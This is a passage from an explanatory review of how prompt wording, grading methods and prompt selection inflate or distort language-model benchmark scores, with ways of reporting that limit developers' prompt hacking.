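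Kendall's W, calculated for each task, measures how similarly different wordings rank the models. It is 1 if every wording puts the models in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter. It was between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder tasks from the BIG-bench collection, and between 0.32 and 0.91 on the 14 tasks with human-written instructions.

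On 15 of the first 25 tasks, at least one pair of wordings ranked the models in largely opposite orders. This is less surprising than it sounds, because 175 wordings make more than 15,000 pairs. Each score also came from only 100 items, so its standard error could be as high as five percentage points.

Some of the most extreme results look like grading problems. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 4% when asked "Compare the length of {word1} and {word2}. Which one is longer?", and 70% when the two words had quotation marks around them. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a score of 4% probably means that most replies took a form the grading script didn't accept. On the 15 harder BIG-bench tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues added an example of the expected answer format to every instruction, and model rankings agreed better across prompts than on the simple language tasks. The tasks and the set of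 models also differed, so this is only weak evidence that grading explains the differences between prompts.

### How a marking program rejects a right answer

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested the grading explanation by running seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They graded the replies with the usual programs where these existed, and also with an LLM judge, a language model that reads the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply matches the correct answer.

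On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the usual program was log-likelihood scoring. It calculates the probability the language model assigns to each option as the next piece of text and counts the most probable option as the model's answer, so the model doesn't write a reply.

The model may have been about to write something other than an option letter. One of the 12 templates asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will start with "I" and may give every bare option letter a tiny probability at that point. The most probable letter may then have little to do with the answer the model would have given at the end of the sentence.

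Rigid answer matching fails in a simpler way, by marking down correct answers for their wording or format. NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, is normally scored by counting the words that the model's answer shares with the correct one. If the correct answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", it gets half marks. For mathematics problems, a program may look for the final answer inside a particular piece of formatting code and find nothing if the model leaves the code out.

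A more flexible grading program can avoid much of this. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, Hua and colleagues graded answers with software that simplifies expressions and recognises equivalent ones. The models' rankings were then almost as consistent across the 12 templates as they were with the LLM judge.

Log-likelihood scoring can also account for different phrasings. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores each option by its most probable paraphrase. It reports that paraphrasing only the correct option inflated the scores of large open models by 5 to 9 points, so every option needs paraphrases.

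### What changed with an LLM judge

The largest change was for Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge. With log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy across the templates ranged from 25%, which is what guessing among four options would produce, to 90%. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points with the LLM judge.

Rankings also became more consistent. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates for the four open models, where 1 means that all templates produced the same order.

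| Benchmark | Log-likelihood scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On GPQA Diamond, the ranking of the open models still depended a good deal on the template. Hua and colleagues also report 0.90 for this benchmark, but that figure includes three commercial models, which couldn't be scored by log-likelihood.

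Replacing log-likelihood scoring with a judge also changes what the model does. The model writes nothing under log-likelihood scoring, but the judge grades a written reply, which may include some reasoning before the answer. Some of the improvement could therefore come from letting the model write. NarrativeQA is a cleaner test because both methods grade the same written answers. The rank correlation there rose to 0.87, though the paper gives both 0.40 and 0.59 as the starting value.

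To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had three students mark the answers obtained with each of the 12 templates on 50 questions from each benchmark. The students' majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.92). On 73% of the questions, the model was either right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness.

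On the GPQA questions, however, the figure was only 52%, so on nearly half of them at least one template changed whether Gemma-2 was right. The average score can still stay steady, because some answers become right as others become wrong.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, found many more such changes when they rewrote the questions themselves. They gave eight open models about 20 rewritten versions of each question and graded the answers with an LLM judge that accepts "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original versions of 500 school mathematics problems. It solved 99.2% of the problems in at least one version, but only 38.2% in every version.

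No developer could reach 99.2% by choosing a prompt, because that figure picks the best version separately for each problem. The 38.2% figure picks the worst. The results do show that a model's answers still depend on wording when marking is lenient, but how often they change is less certain. On average, rewriting a question turned a correct answer into a wrong one for 46% of questions in the main experiment, but for 34% when Thakur and colleagues used different models to write the versions, check them and mark the answers. They didn't compare the judge's marks with human ones.

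### If the grading is to blame, which score is right?

The grading view sometimes supports reporting the best-prompt score. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's best log-likelihood score was 90%, the same as its average with the LLM judge. A developer who tried all 12 templates and published the highest log-likelihood score would have reported roughly the right number. The typical-prompt score would have been far too low, because it averaged in templates that log-likelihood scoring handled badly.

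Even if differences between prompts come mostly from grading, a developer who reports the best of several prompts would still gain an unfair advantage over a competitor who used a single template and happened to get a bad one. Rigid grading makes prompt hacking more rewarding, because the developer only has to find a wording that produces replies in the expected form. Developers can keep exploiting these differences until the benchmark's maintainers correct the grading, after which little is left to exploit.

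### Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Hua and colleagues. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models on multiple-choice questions, and changed each question in 15 ways that should not change the right answer. Some changes add typos or extra spaces, or delete small words. Others put quotation marks or blank lines around the question, paraphrase it, or tell the model to adopt a persona.

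They divide the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let Y be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, D the question and P the version of it. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first part is large when the model consistently finds some questions easy and others hard, and the second is large when it gets the same question right in some versions and wrong in others. A question that the model gets right in eight versions out of ten contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the average in the second part. A model's "brittleness" is the second part's share of the total, which was around half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

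Brittleness can be high even when every prompt gets the same score. Suppose a model takes a test with ten prompts and misses a different tenth of the questions with each. It then gets every question right with nine prompts and wrong with one, so the first part is zero and the brittleness is 100%. But every prompt scores 90%, so a developer would gain nothing by choosing among them.

The scores themselves are more useful here. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over six benchmarks, without worked examples in the prompt.

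| Model | Original | Best of 15 versions | Worst of 15 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 80.1 | 72.2 (extra spaces) |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 74.8 | 64.7 (typos) |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 81.4 | 74.0 (typos) |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 78.5 | 62.0 (quotation marks) |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 76.1 | 66.4 (typos) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 66.7 | 58.9 (typos) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 67.0 | 54.2 (quotation marks) |
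| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 46.7 | 21.9 (quotation marks) |

The largest drop, about 21 points, came from putting five quotation marks at each end of the question. Typos lowered scores the most for four of the models, but the default setting gives every word a 50% chance of being selected for a typo, so the questions had more typos than most people would make.

The changes to the questions lowered scores much more than they raised them. The paper's summary figures also show this, although its "range" doesn't match its definition. The paper defines range as the best version's score minus the worst's, which for GPT-5 and word-level changes would be 70.4 − 64.7 = 5.7 points. It reports 9.3, the same as the "drop", which is the fall from the original to the worst version in a group of changes. The calculation must have counted the original question as one of the versions, so range minus drop is the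 gain over the original. In most groups, that gain is close to zero.

This suggests that a developer who already has a clean prompt can gain little from edits like these. It is weaker evidence about a real prompt search, because Romanou and colleagues set out to imitate careless users, and a developer looking for a higher score would not try typos. Paraphrasing is closest to what a developer would do, and it produced the gains of 2.4 and 3.2 points for the two Llama 3.1 models. The results in the table also come from making the same change on all six benchmarks, whereas a developer could choose a different one for each.

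### Rankings, and signs of missed answers

Romanou and colleagues report that a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure counts any alteration, even a swap of two neighbouring models, which leaves a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original ranking. The average correlation was between 0.84 and 0.89 for paraphrases and 0.63 for added blank lines, so some rankings changed by much more than one swap. Every model received the same change, whereas a developer would change the prompt only for its own model.

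One result shows how a developer could benefit from its choice of prompt. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, Qwen3 32B led Llama 3.3 70B by 65.1% to 53.8%. With additions to the prompt, such as a persona, Llama's average rose to 65.6% and Qwen's fell to 53.7%. If Llama's developer had used the additions and Qwen's had not, Llama would have scored slightly higher than Qwen.

Both original scores are strangely low, though. Aali and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B, a much smaller model, scored 80.2% on GSM8K with HELM's standard prompt. Most likely, the marking program missed many correct answers in Brittlebench, and the additions changed how often this happened.

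The multiple-choice results show similar signs of a grading effect. The grading program for these questions accepts an answer only if the model puts it inside a special tag. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, about half of what guessing would give, when the prompt included worked examples and had quotation marks around the question. Many of its answers were probably outside the tag.

A separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 left out questions where a program couldn't extract an answer. Typos, deleted words and extra spaces then lowered the model's accuracy by 2.8 points, compared with an average of 5.1 points for the same three changes in the main results. The comparison is rough, because the main results weight the six benchmarks equally, while the separate analysis seems to pool all the questions. If the comparison holds, failures to extract an answer explain some of the drop and damage to the questions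 explains the rest.

Some of the worst failures in Brittlebench came from the models' answers rather than from grading. On HumanEval, word-level changes lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied these changes into their code, for example by writing the variable "number" as "numbe r", and the programs wouldn't run.

### Models that reason before answering

Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) ran it with full reasoning on the US law school admission test, along with seven other reasoning models. Each model answered 1,037 past questions with each of three prompts. One asked for the answer, one set out a method and told the model it was an expert instructor, and one asked for only a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%.

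These models had almost no room to improve, so the result is limited evidence about harder tests. The results for two much weaker models in the study are more informative. They scored between 57% and 63%, and each model's scores under the three prompts differed by no more than 1.5 points.

On a shorter test of 77 questions, however, one of the two scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% with the three prompts. A developer with only the short test would have chosen the third prompt and reported a gain of 17 points over the first. On the 1,037 questions, the third prompt scored half a point lower than the first.

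The short test also produced the perfect scores in the paper's title. Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly only with the plain prompt, and DeepSeek-R1 did so only with the other two. Ku reports all the results, so this isn't prompt hacking, but a claim such as "first perfect score" can depend on the prompt even when changing the prompt changes the score by only a question or two.

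None of the studies described so far tested the leading commercial models of 2026. If those models interpret badly worded prompts more accurately, they may be less sensitive to wording than these results suggest.

### Where the grading explanation doesn't reach

Embedding models don't write answers, so grading programs that misread answers can't explain the differences between prompts that Kostiuk and Enevoldsen measured. The test may still reward the wrong thing, as Myntti and colleagues suspect of ARCChallenge, but an LLM judge wouldn't fix that.

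Even when a language model's scores vary little between prompts, reporting the best one raises its score. The best of 12 prompts is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so with Gemma-2's standard deviation of 0.5 points, a developer would gain about 0.8 points. That can be enough to change the order of models near the top of a leaderboard. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 96.2% on ARC-Challenge and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 95.9%. Gemini's standard deviation was also 0.5 points, so its best template would be expected to score about 96.7%, above GPT-4.1-mini's average.

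Much of the remaining spread may be luck. Judging by the students' marks for Gemma-2, two templates disagreed on about 4% of the ARC-Challenge questions. The test set has 1,172 questions, so by the earlier formula, √(d/2n), luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, most of the 0.5 observed. The estimate comes from only 50 questions, but it suggests that better marking removes more of the prompt's real effect than of the luck.

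### Choosing the judge's prompt

An LLM judge needs its own prompt, which a developer can also select. The developer could have the judge grade the same set of model answers using several differently worded instructions, then publish the highest score.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how often a judge's verdict depends on the wording of its instructions. The researchers tested 25 judges, including recent models such as Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3. One pair of instructions was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." Some judges give different verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, so the researchers also repeated each prompt and subtracted that disagreement.

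On average, rewording reduced a judge's agreement with itself by 5.7 percentage points for factual statements, 4.5 for choosing the better of two replies and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. The loss was 18.1 points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from one to five. It fell to 7.4 points when the researchers reduced the scale to high or low, so more than half of the loss came from having five possible ratings.

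Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found a larger effect in a much smaller test, with ten questions and two OpenAI judges. Switching to a second template changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. The competing replies were deliberately close in quality, which makes verdicts easier to change.

Neither study shows how much a benchmark score would move. If a new wording changes 6% of a judge's verdicts, the score could shift by anything from zero points, if the changes cancel out, to six, if they all go the same way. The judges in these studies also had no answer key, while those of Hua and colleagues only had to compare a reply with the correct answer. That task is easier, so the wording should matter less.

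The choice of judge can still make some difference. Hua and colleagues had two models mark the same ARC-Challenge answers. The two judges gave nearly identical results for six of the seven models tested. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose standard deviation across templates was 0.5 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 2.0 points when Gemini marked its own answers. Its average score was also 0.8 points lower when it was the judge. If the Gemini judge marked the answers from one or two templates several points too low, that would explain both differences.

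A benchmark can remove these choices by specifying the judge and its instructions. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, comes with an official judging prompt, so a developer who rewords it is no longer reporting a standard SimpleQA score.

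## Does the advantage of the chosen prompt hold on new test items?

The simplest test is to choose a prompt on one set of items and score it on another. If the prompt's lead disappears on the new items, it was an error, but if it holds, it is a real property of that model and prompt together, and people who want to judge models at their best prompt can defend reporting it.

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models over at most three rounds, and normally kept the rewrite with the highest validation score. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA on an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. GEPA is an optimiser that rewrites a model's prompt using a record of what the model did. Their reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is zero for a wrong answer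 and otherwise measures citation quality. The table gives average gains over the original prompt in percentage points, or in hundredths of that reward.

| Search | Items used to choose | Gain on those items | New items | Gain on new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitra and Mahmud, seven runs on four benchmarks | 14–32 | 15.0 | 30–49 | 8.9 |
| Mitra and Mahmud, ten runs on subjects from MMLU | 25 | 2.9 | 63–66 | 2.6 |
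| Lumer and colleagues, research agent | 24 | 20.2 | 500 | 7.9 |

On average, part of the gain held on new items in every row, but single runs were much less predictable. When classifying legal evidence, GPT-4.1 Mini gained 20 points (five answers) on 25 validation items and 2 points (one answer) on 49 new items. Of the 12 rewritten prompts that improved the validation score, three did worse than the original prompt on new items. The sets of new items are also small, so one or two lucky answers could change a run's result.

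On Lumer and colleagues' 500 new tasks, the winning prompt scored 0.781, down from 0.874 on the validation tasks, while the original prompt scored 0.702, up from 0.672. The winning prompt's lead therefore shrank from 0.202 to 0.079. Nearly half its words were memorised answers to training questions, but these probably don't explain the fall, because the training and validation tasks had no topics in common and the answers earned no extra reward even on the training questions. Lumer and colleagues attribute the fall to the small number of validation tasks and the noisy LLM judges that scored them. The remaining gain came mostly from general advice, since a handwritten version of that advice largely reproduced it.

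A larger search can widen the gap. In *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025), a search that kept rewriting its best prompts raised the score on a reasoning task from 0.40 to 0.80, measured on the items used in the search. Across the study's tasks, test scores tended to level off while scores on the search items kept rising.

All these searches rewrote prompts freely for models that generate text, so they are only a rough guide to the effect of trying short instructions for an embedding model. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen could measure how much of their gains holds on new items by choosing prompts on half of each dataset and scoring them on the other half.

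A prompt that passes this test may still work poorly for users whose data differ from the benchmark. *TextReg* (2026) warns that an optimised prompt can do well on unseen items from the same source but worse on harder or slightly different tasks, often because it has accumulated narrow instructions.

### How often the top prompt changes

In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same prompt would rank first on a different sample of questions. They wrote 20 prompts each for GSM8K and MMLU and tried them on three small open models. For each model and benchmark, they ranked the prompts on five random samples of 50 questions, five of 100 and five of 200.

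In five samples of 200 MMLU questions each, Mistral-7B had a different best prompt every time. Qwen2.5-7B had four different best prompts, although its full prompt rankings were similar across samples, with an average rank correlation of 0.86. Averaged over the six combinations of model and benchmark, increasing the sample size from 50 to 200 questions only reduced the number of different best prompts in five samples from 3.8 to 3.5.

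Du and colleagues found that poor prompts reliably finished low and that most changes in rank occurred among prompts with similar scores. The winning prompt can therefore still beat a typical prompt on new items even if it no longer ranks first. If five of the 20 prompts are equally good and the rest are poor, which of the five wins is a matter of chance, but any of them will still beat the typical prompt on new items. In this case, a developer can fairly say that the chosen prompt is better than most, but not that it is the best.

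Du and colleagues tried to make the choice more reliable by penalising prompts whose scores varied a lot between samples. They chose a prompt on four samples and scored it on the fifth. The penalty did better than picking the highest average in six of 18 comparisons, did worse in four and made no difference in eight.

### Scoring the winner or scoring the whole search

If another sample would have picked another winner, it matters whose performance a score is meant to predict. Someone who copies a published prompt wants to know how that prompt will do on new items. Someone who will run the same search on their own data wants to know how well such searches turn out on average. Zhang and colleagues, who wrote *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, define this second quantity as

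θ(B) = E[score of prompt â(D, B) on a new item]

where D is the set of items used in the search, B is the budget for the search, and â(D, B) is the prompt it returns. The average covers different sets D, random choices made during the search, and new items. The winner's score on D answers neither person's question, because the search used D to choose it.

Their reporting method, SIREN, starts after the search has finished and needs a separate pool of items:

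1. Freeze the shortlist of prompts that the search kept.
2. Split the pool into two halves at random, and repeat this ten times.
3. In each split, score the prompts on the first half and turn the scores into weights, so that better prompts count for more.
4. Score the same prompts on the second half and take their weighted average.
5. Average the results of the ten splits.
6. For a confidence interval, calculate how much each item contributed to the result, through both the weights and the scores. Then reweight the items at random 2,000 times to simulate drawing other pools.

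The last step doesn't repeat the search, which makes it cheap.

Zhang and colleagues applied SIREN to mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. They tested 11 open models with two search methods, random search and DSPy's MIPROv2, at four budgets from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens. The searches used 100 questions, and the separate pools had 1,251 mathematics questions and 1,101 law questions. They compared SIREN with the usual practice of scoring every shortlisted prompt on the whole pool and reporting the highest score.

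The table shows how far that highest score exceeded a reference value, in percentage points. It also shows how often each method agreed with the reference on whether the tuned system beat the default prompt. Each row covers 44 combinations of model and budget.

| Subject and search | Highest score above reference | Agreement, highest score | Agreement, SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.1 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
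| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.4 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | 1.9 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.0 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

With DSPy and a budget of 1.5 million tokens, for example, the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on mathematics with its default prompt and 21.4% with the best tuned prompt, so tuning appeared to help. But the reference score was 19.3%, which suggests that tuning slightly lowered performance.

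Most of these differences come from how the reference is calculated, not from a winner's curse. The reference is SIREN's own weighted average over 100,000 random splits of the same questions, so SIREN should come close to it. The weights are also nearly equal. SIREN gives a prompt with score s a weight proportional to exp(s/τ), where scores run from 0 to 1 and Zhang and colleagues set τ to 1. If one prompt in a shortlist of ten beats the other nine by ten points, it gets 10.9% of the weight instead of 10%. The reference is therefore close to a typical-prompt score for the shortlist, but most people who found a prompt that much better would use it far more than a ninth of the time.

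With random search at the smallest budget, the best prompt for Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.4% on mathematics, while the reference was 21.3%. Chance can't plausibly produce an 11-point difference on 1,251 questions, so the shortlist must have contained some very poor prompts.

An appendix by Zhang and colleagues supports this reading. When they compared each method with what its own rule would achieve on resampled questions, the highest score was only 0.22 points too high on average. Using the highest score gave the correct comparison between tuning and the default in 165 of 176 cases, the same number as SIREN. This check probably understates the winner's curse because it treats the observed questions as the whole population, so a prompt that did well on the full set by chance keeps that advantage when the questions are resampled.

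The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of how much luck the check misses. With a correlation of 0.8 between prompts, as in the earlier example, the best of ten equally good prompts would gain about 0.8 points from luck on the mathematics questions and 0.9 on the law questions. These figures are upper limits because luck adds less when some prompts are better than others. For random search, most of the 3.1-point gap on mathematics and at least about half of the 1.9-point gap on law would therefore remain on new questions.

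A prompt can lead the shortlist without beating the default, though. On mathematics, with random search at the smallest budget, the best of the ten prompts scored below the default for six of the 11 models.

Luck matters much more when all the prompts are equally good. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with 500 items and prompts that all had a true score of about 59.6%. Reporting the best of three prompts raised the score by 1.5 points, and reporting the best of 50 raised it by 4.0. A developer with 50 prompts beat an equally good competitor with three prompts 94% of the time. These estimates are high because any two simulated prompts would differ on about 37% of the items, compared with 3% to 20% in Hu and Tang's runs.

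### The limits of SIREN's guarantee

Zhang and colleagues prove that SIREN's confidence intervals are accurate for large pools under conditions that include fixing the shortlist before anyone looks at the pool. A developer who has already used every benchmark item in the search therefore has none left to run SIREN on. The intervals also cover only the prompts from one completed search, not the variation that would come from searching again with other items.

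Zhang and colleagues ran the search ten times for Qwen3-8B on law questions. The prompts it returned averaged 35.2% on new questions, while the weighted average from a single run was 34.7%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −3.0 to 1.9 points, which is too wide to show that one can substitute for the other.

The proof also requires smooth selection, meaning that a small change in the scores changes the weights only slightly. Picking the single best prompt breaks this condition, because one extra right answer can move all the weight to another prompt. In simulations with two prompts of slightly different quality, intervals that should have contained the right value 95% of the time did so only 89.8% of the time when the method picked a single winner, compared with at least 93.7% with smooth weights. Near-ties cause this shortfall, and Du and colleagues found that they are common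 among the top prompts. SIREN's guarantee therefore doesn't cover releasing a single prompt, which is what most developers do.

### Comparing the best gain with chance

Another approach is to keep the single winner and calculate how large its gain would be if no prompt were better than the original. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, did this for worst-group scores, which divide a test into groups, such as languages, and count only the group on which the model did worst. Researchers use these scores to check that a model works for everyone.

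Their pool included prompts that several optimisers had chosen on separate validation data, and 11 simple edits to one line of the original prompt. They ran them all on Gemma 3 12B and picked the one with the largest gain in worst-group accuracy. To find the gain expected from luck, they resampled the test items 4,000 times, subtracted each prompt's observed gain so that every prompt was level with the original on average, and recorded the largest remaining gain each time. They used the same resampled items for every prompt, so unlike the earlier formula, this calculation doesn't require the prompts' results to be independent.

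| Task | Prompts | Best gain (points) | Expected from luck (points) | Chance of a gain this large from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, toxic comments about eight identity groups | 36 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 74% |
| MultiNLI, contradictions in ten genres of text | 33 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.4% |
| Toxic comments in six languages | 20 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 13% |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points, which is less than chance alone would normally produce. A developer could still have published that gain as an improvement. On MultiNLI, the gain was almost certainly real.

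A real gain may fall within the range of chance if the test is too small. Marchenko and Somov showed this with MultiNLI, where 17 of the 22 optimised prompts were significantly better than the original on the full test. When they split the same answers into ten random groups and looked at the worst group, none of the 17 gains was significant. The prompts had the same effect, but each group contained only a tenth of the items. On CivilComments, no prompt significantly improved accuracy even on the full test.

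Worst-group scores can also understate an improvement. In the test with six languages, the original prompt did worst on Amharic. One optimised prompt raised accuracy on Amharic by 6.1 points, a significant gain, but German then became the worst language after a small drop that could easily be chance. The worst-group score therefore rose by only 2.4 points. Marchenko and Somov call such a gain deflated. This differs from prompt deflation because a change in which group is worst, rather than an unusually bad prompt, reduces the measured gain.

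Marchenko and Somov then tested the four prompts with significant gains on the group that had originally done worst on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. None of the gains held on either model. One prompt did significantly worse than the original on both, and another did so on GPT-4o-mini. If the gains on Gemma had been luck, the prompts should have performed about as well as the original on the other models, so the losses suggest that the optimisers had fitted them to Gemma's particular mistakes, though four prompts are a small sample. This wouldn't affect a leaderboard score for Gemma, because the prompt only has to work with Gemma, but a user who switches models would have to search for a new prompt.

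### Evidence that reusing a test does little harm

The best evidence against these concerns comes from machine-learning contests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared two sets of scores from 120 Kaggle competitions: scores on the public part of each test, which contestants saw during the competition, and scores on the private part, which Kaggle revealed only at the end. If contestants had been fitting their models to the public items, their public scores should have been clearly higher than their private ones.

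In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was usually within two points, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. Five competitions had larger gaps. One had a test set that wasn't split at random, one had recordings from only seven people, and the other three had very small test sets. The most popular competition, with more than 35,000 submissions, had almost no gap.

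Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top tenth of submissions separately, since selection should distort those scores most. In the four most popular accuracy competitions, the gaps among these submissions were about one point at most. Some gaps were too large to be chance, so there was probably some overfitting, but too little to obscure which submissions were good.

An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes a similar pattern for the image benchmarks of the 2010s. Researchers tested models on the same public items for years. The models' scores didn't carry over to new datasets, but their rankings largely did. According to the essay, rankings on today's language-model benchmarks are unlikely to be as stable, partly because developers no longer train on the same data.

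The Kaggle result transfers poorly to prompt searches on small benchmarks, mainly because those benchmarks have far fewer test items. Three of the four most popular accuracy competitions had more than 50,000 public test items, and Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 as a reasonable minimum for a whole test set. By the earlier formula, again with a correlation of 0.8 and 70% accuracy, choosing the best of 35,000 equally good prompts on 10,000 items would raise the score by about 0.9 points through luck alone, while choosing the best of only ten on 500 items would raise it by 1.4.

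Kaggle contestants also had a reason to hold back that MTEB contributors lack, because only the private score decided who won.

The feedback also differs. Kaggle contestants saw a score for each submission but not the correct answers, whereas anyone who downloads a public benchmark can read the questions and answers and write what they learn into the prompt. To measure how much this could matter, Mitra and Mahmud ran a separate experiment in which their optimiser could see the test examples. The resulting prompt scored 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld the examples.

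## Which ways of reporting scores prevent prompt hacking?

The most direct way to stop developers from choosing a favourable prompt is to require a single prompt for each task. Benchmarks such as BIG-bench and HELM give every model the same instruction for a given task. A developer who substitutes a better wording breaks the rules, and anyone can detect this by rerunning the model with the required prompt.

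Testing every model with the same prompt can favor some models over others, because no wording suits them all. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, ran 15 open models with 100 prompt templates on MMLU and found no templates that consistently worked best across models. *State of What Art?* compared each model's score on a benchmark's original instructions with its average over many paraphrases. Alpaca-13B scored more than one standard deviation above its average on seven of ten simple language tasks, while Flan-T5-XXL scored 3.8 standard deviations below its average on one of the ten.

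A fixed prompt is only one of many plausible prompts and happens to suit some models better than others, so the score measures neither a model's typical performance nor its best. Fixing the prompt works best if the differences between wordings come mainly from grading errors, because a better grading program would then remove most of them.

When a benchmark requires a particular prompt, developers can still raise their scores by training the model on that wording, or by testing several versions of the model and releasing the one that does best with it. Both methods change the model rather than the prompt, so neither is prompt hacking, but users who write their own prompts may still get worse results than the score suggests.

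### Publishing the prompt and the search

Another remedy is to let developers choose their prompts and ask them to publish the score of every prompt they tried. This rules out prompt hacking by definition. Readers who object to best-prompt scores can use the median, while those who defend them can use the maximum and allow for luck.

Publishing only the number of prompts is less useful than publishing every score, but it lets readers estimate how much luck could have contributed. In the earlier example with 500 items, the best of ten equally good prompts gains about 1.4 points by chance. A reader who knows a developer tried ten prompts can treat that as a rough ceiling on the average gain from luck. The reader needs the other nine scores to find out how much the better wording contributed.

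This takes little extra work, because the developer has already run the tests and only has to keep the results. MTEB could add a field for them to the description that contributors fill in. Some developers may not want to reveal their prompts. In 2024, *State of What Art?* observed that the publications on LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini did not disclose the instruction templates used to test them. It acknowledged that withholding templates can help prevent leakage, but said that doing so makes the scores harder to compare. Those models are now several generations old, so this doesn't show what laboratories disclose today.

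Nobody outside a company can check the number of attempts it reports. Even an honest developer may struggle to count them, because it isn't obvious whether a run on 50 items or a corrected typo is a new attempt. Silver asks how to write an informative report when the whole process was "I varied the words until it worked", and says he doesn't have the answer.

### Separate validation items and hidden tests

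A developer can avoid most of these problems by using validation items to choose the prompt, then running only that prompt on the test. *State of What Art?* recommends fresh items for anyone who reports a best-prompt score, and Silver's first recommendation is similar. This method suits people who want to judge models at their best prompt, although developers who search harder for a good prompt still get higher scores.

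On a public benchmark, the rule of choosing prompts on validation items depends on developers' self-restraint. A developer disappointed by the test score can use the validation items to pick a different prompt and test again. After ten rounds, the developer has chosen among ten test scores, even though each prompt came from a proper validation search.

A hidden test makes prompt hacking harder. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes how Kaggle keeps test items under its control. Competitors submit their models, and Kaggle runs them on isolated servers with no network access.

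Some competitions go further and collect the test data after the deadline. In the Konwinski Prize, which tests whether models can fix software problems reported on GitHub, the organisers freeze the submissions for three months and then test them on problems reported during that time. In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins before laboratories determined them. Competitors could not tune a prompt on those test answers because the answers were not yet known.

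Developers can still pick the best of several prompts on a hidden test if they can keep submitting and see a score each time. With 500 hidden items and equally good prompts, the best score from three submissions is about 0.8 points too high on average, the best from ten is 1.4 points too high, and the best from seventy is 2.2 points too high. Allowing only one scored submission removes this bias. Kaggle usually gives feedback on one part of the test and bases the final ranking on another, which removes most of the bias and still lets competitors learn from their attempts.

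The main drawback of a hidden test is that outsiders can't reproduce the results. Sculley and colleagues accept this, arguing that preventing leaks matters more than reproducibility when the two conflict. Most of them work at Kaggle, which runs competitions with hidden tests, so they have an interest in the conclusion. A hidden test also works poorly for models that companies offer only over the internet, because the organiser has to send the test items to the company's servers. Sculley and colleagues advise treating a test as leaked once this happens.

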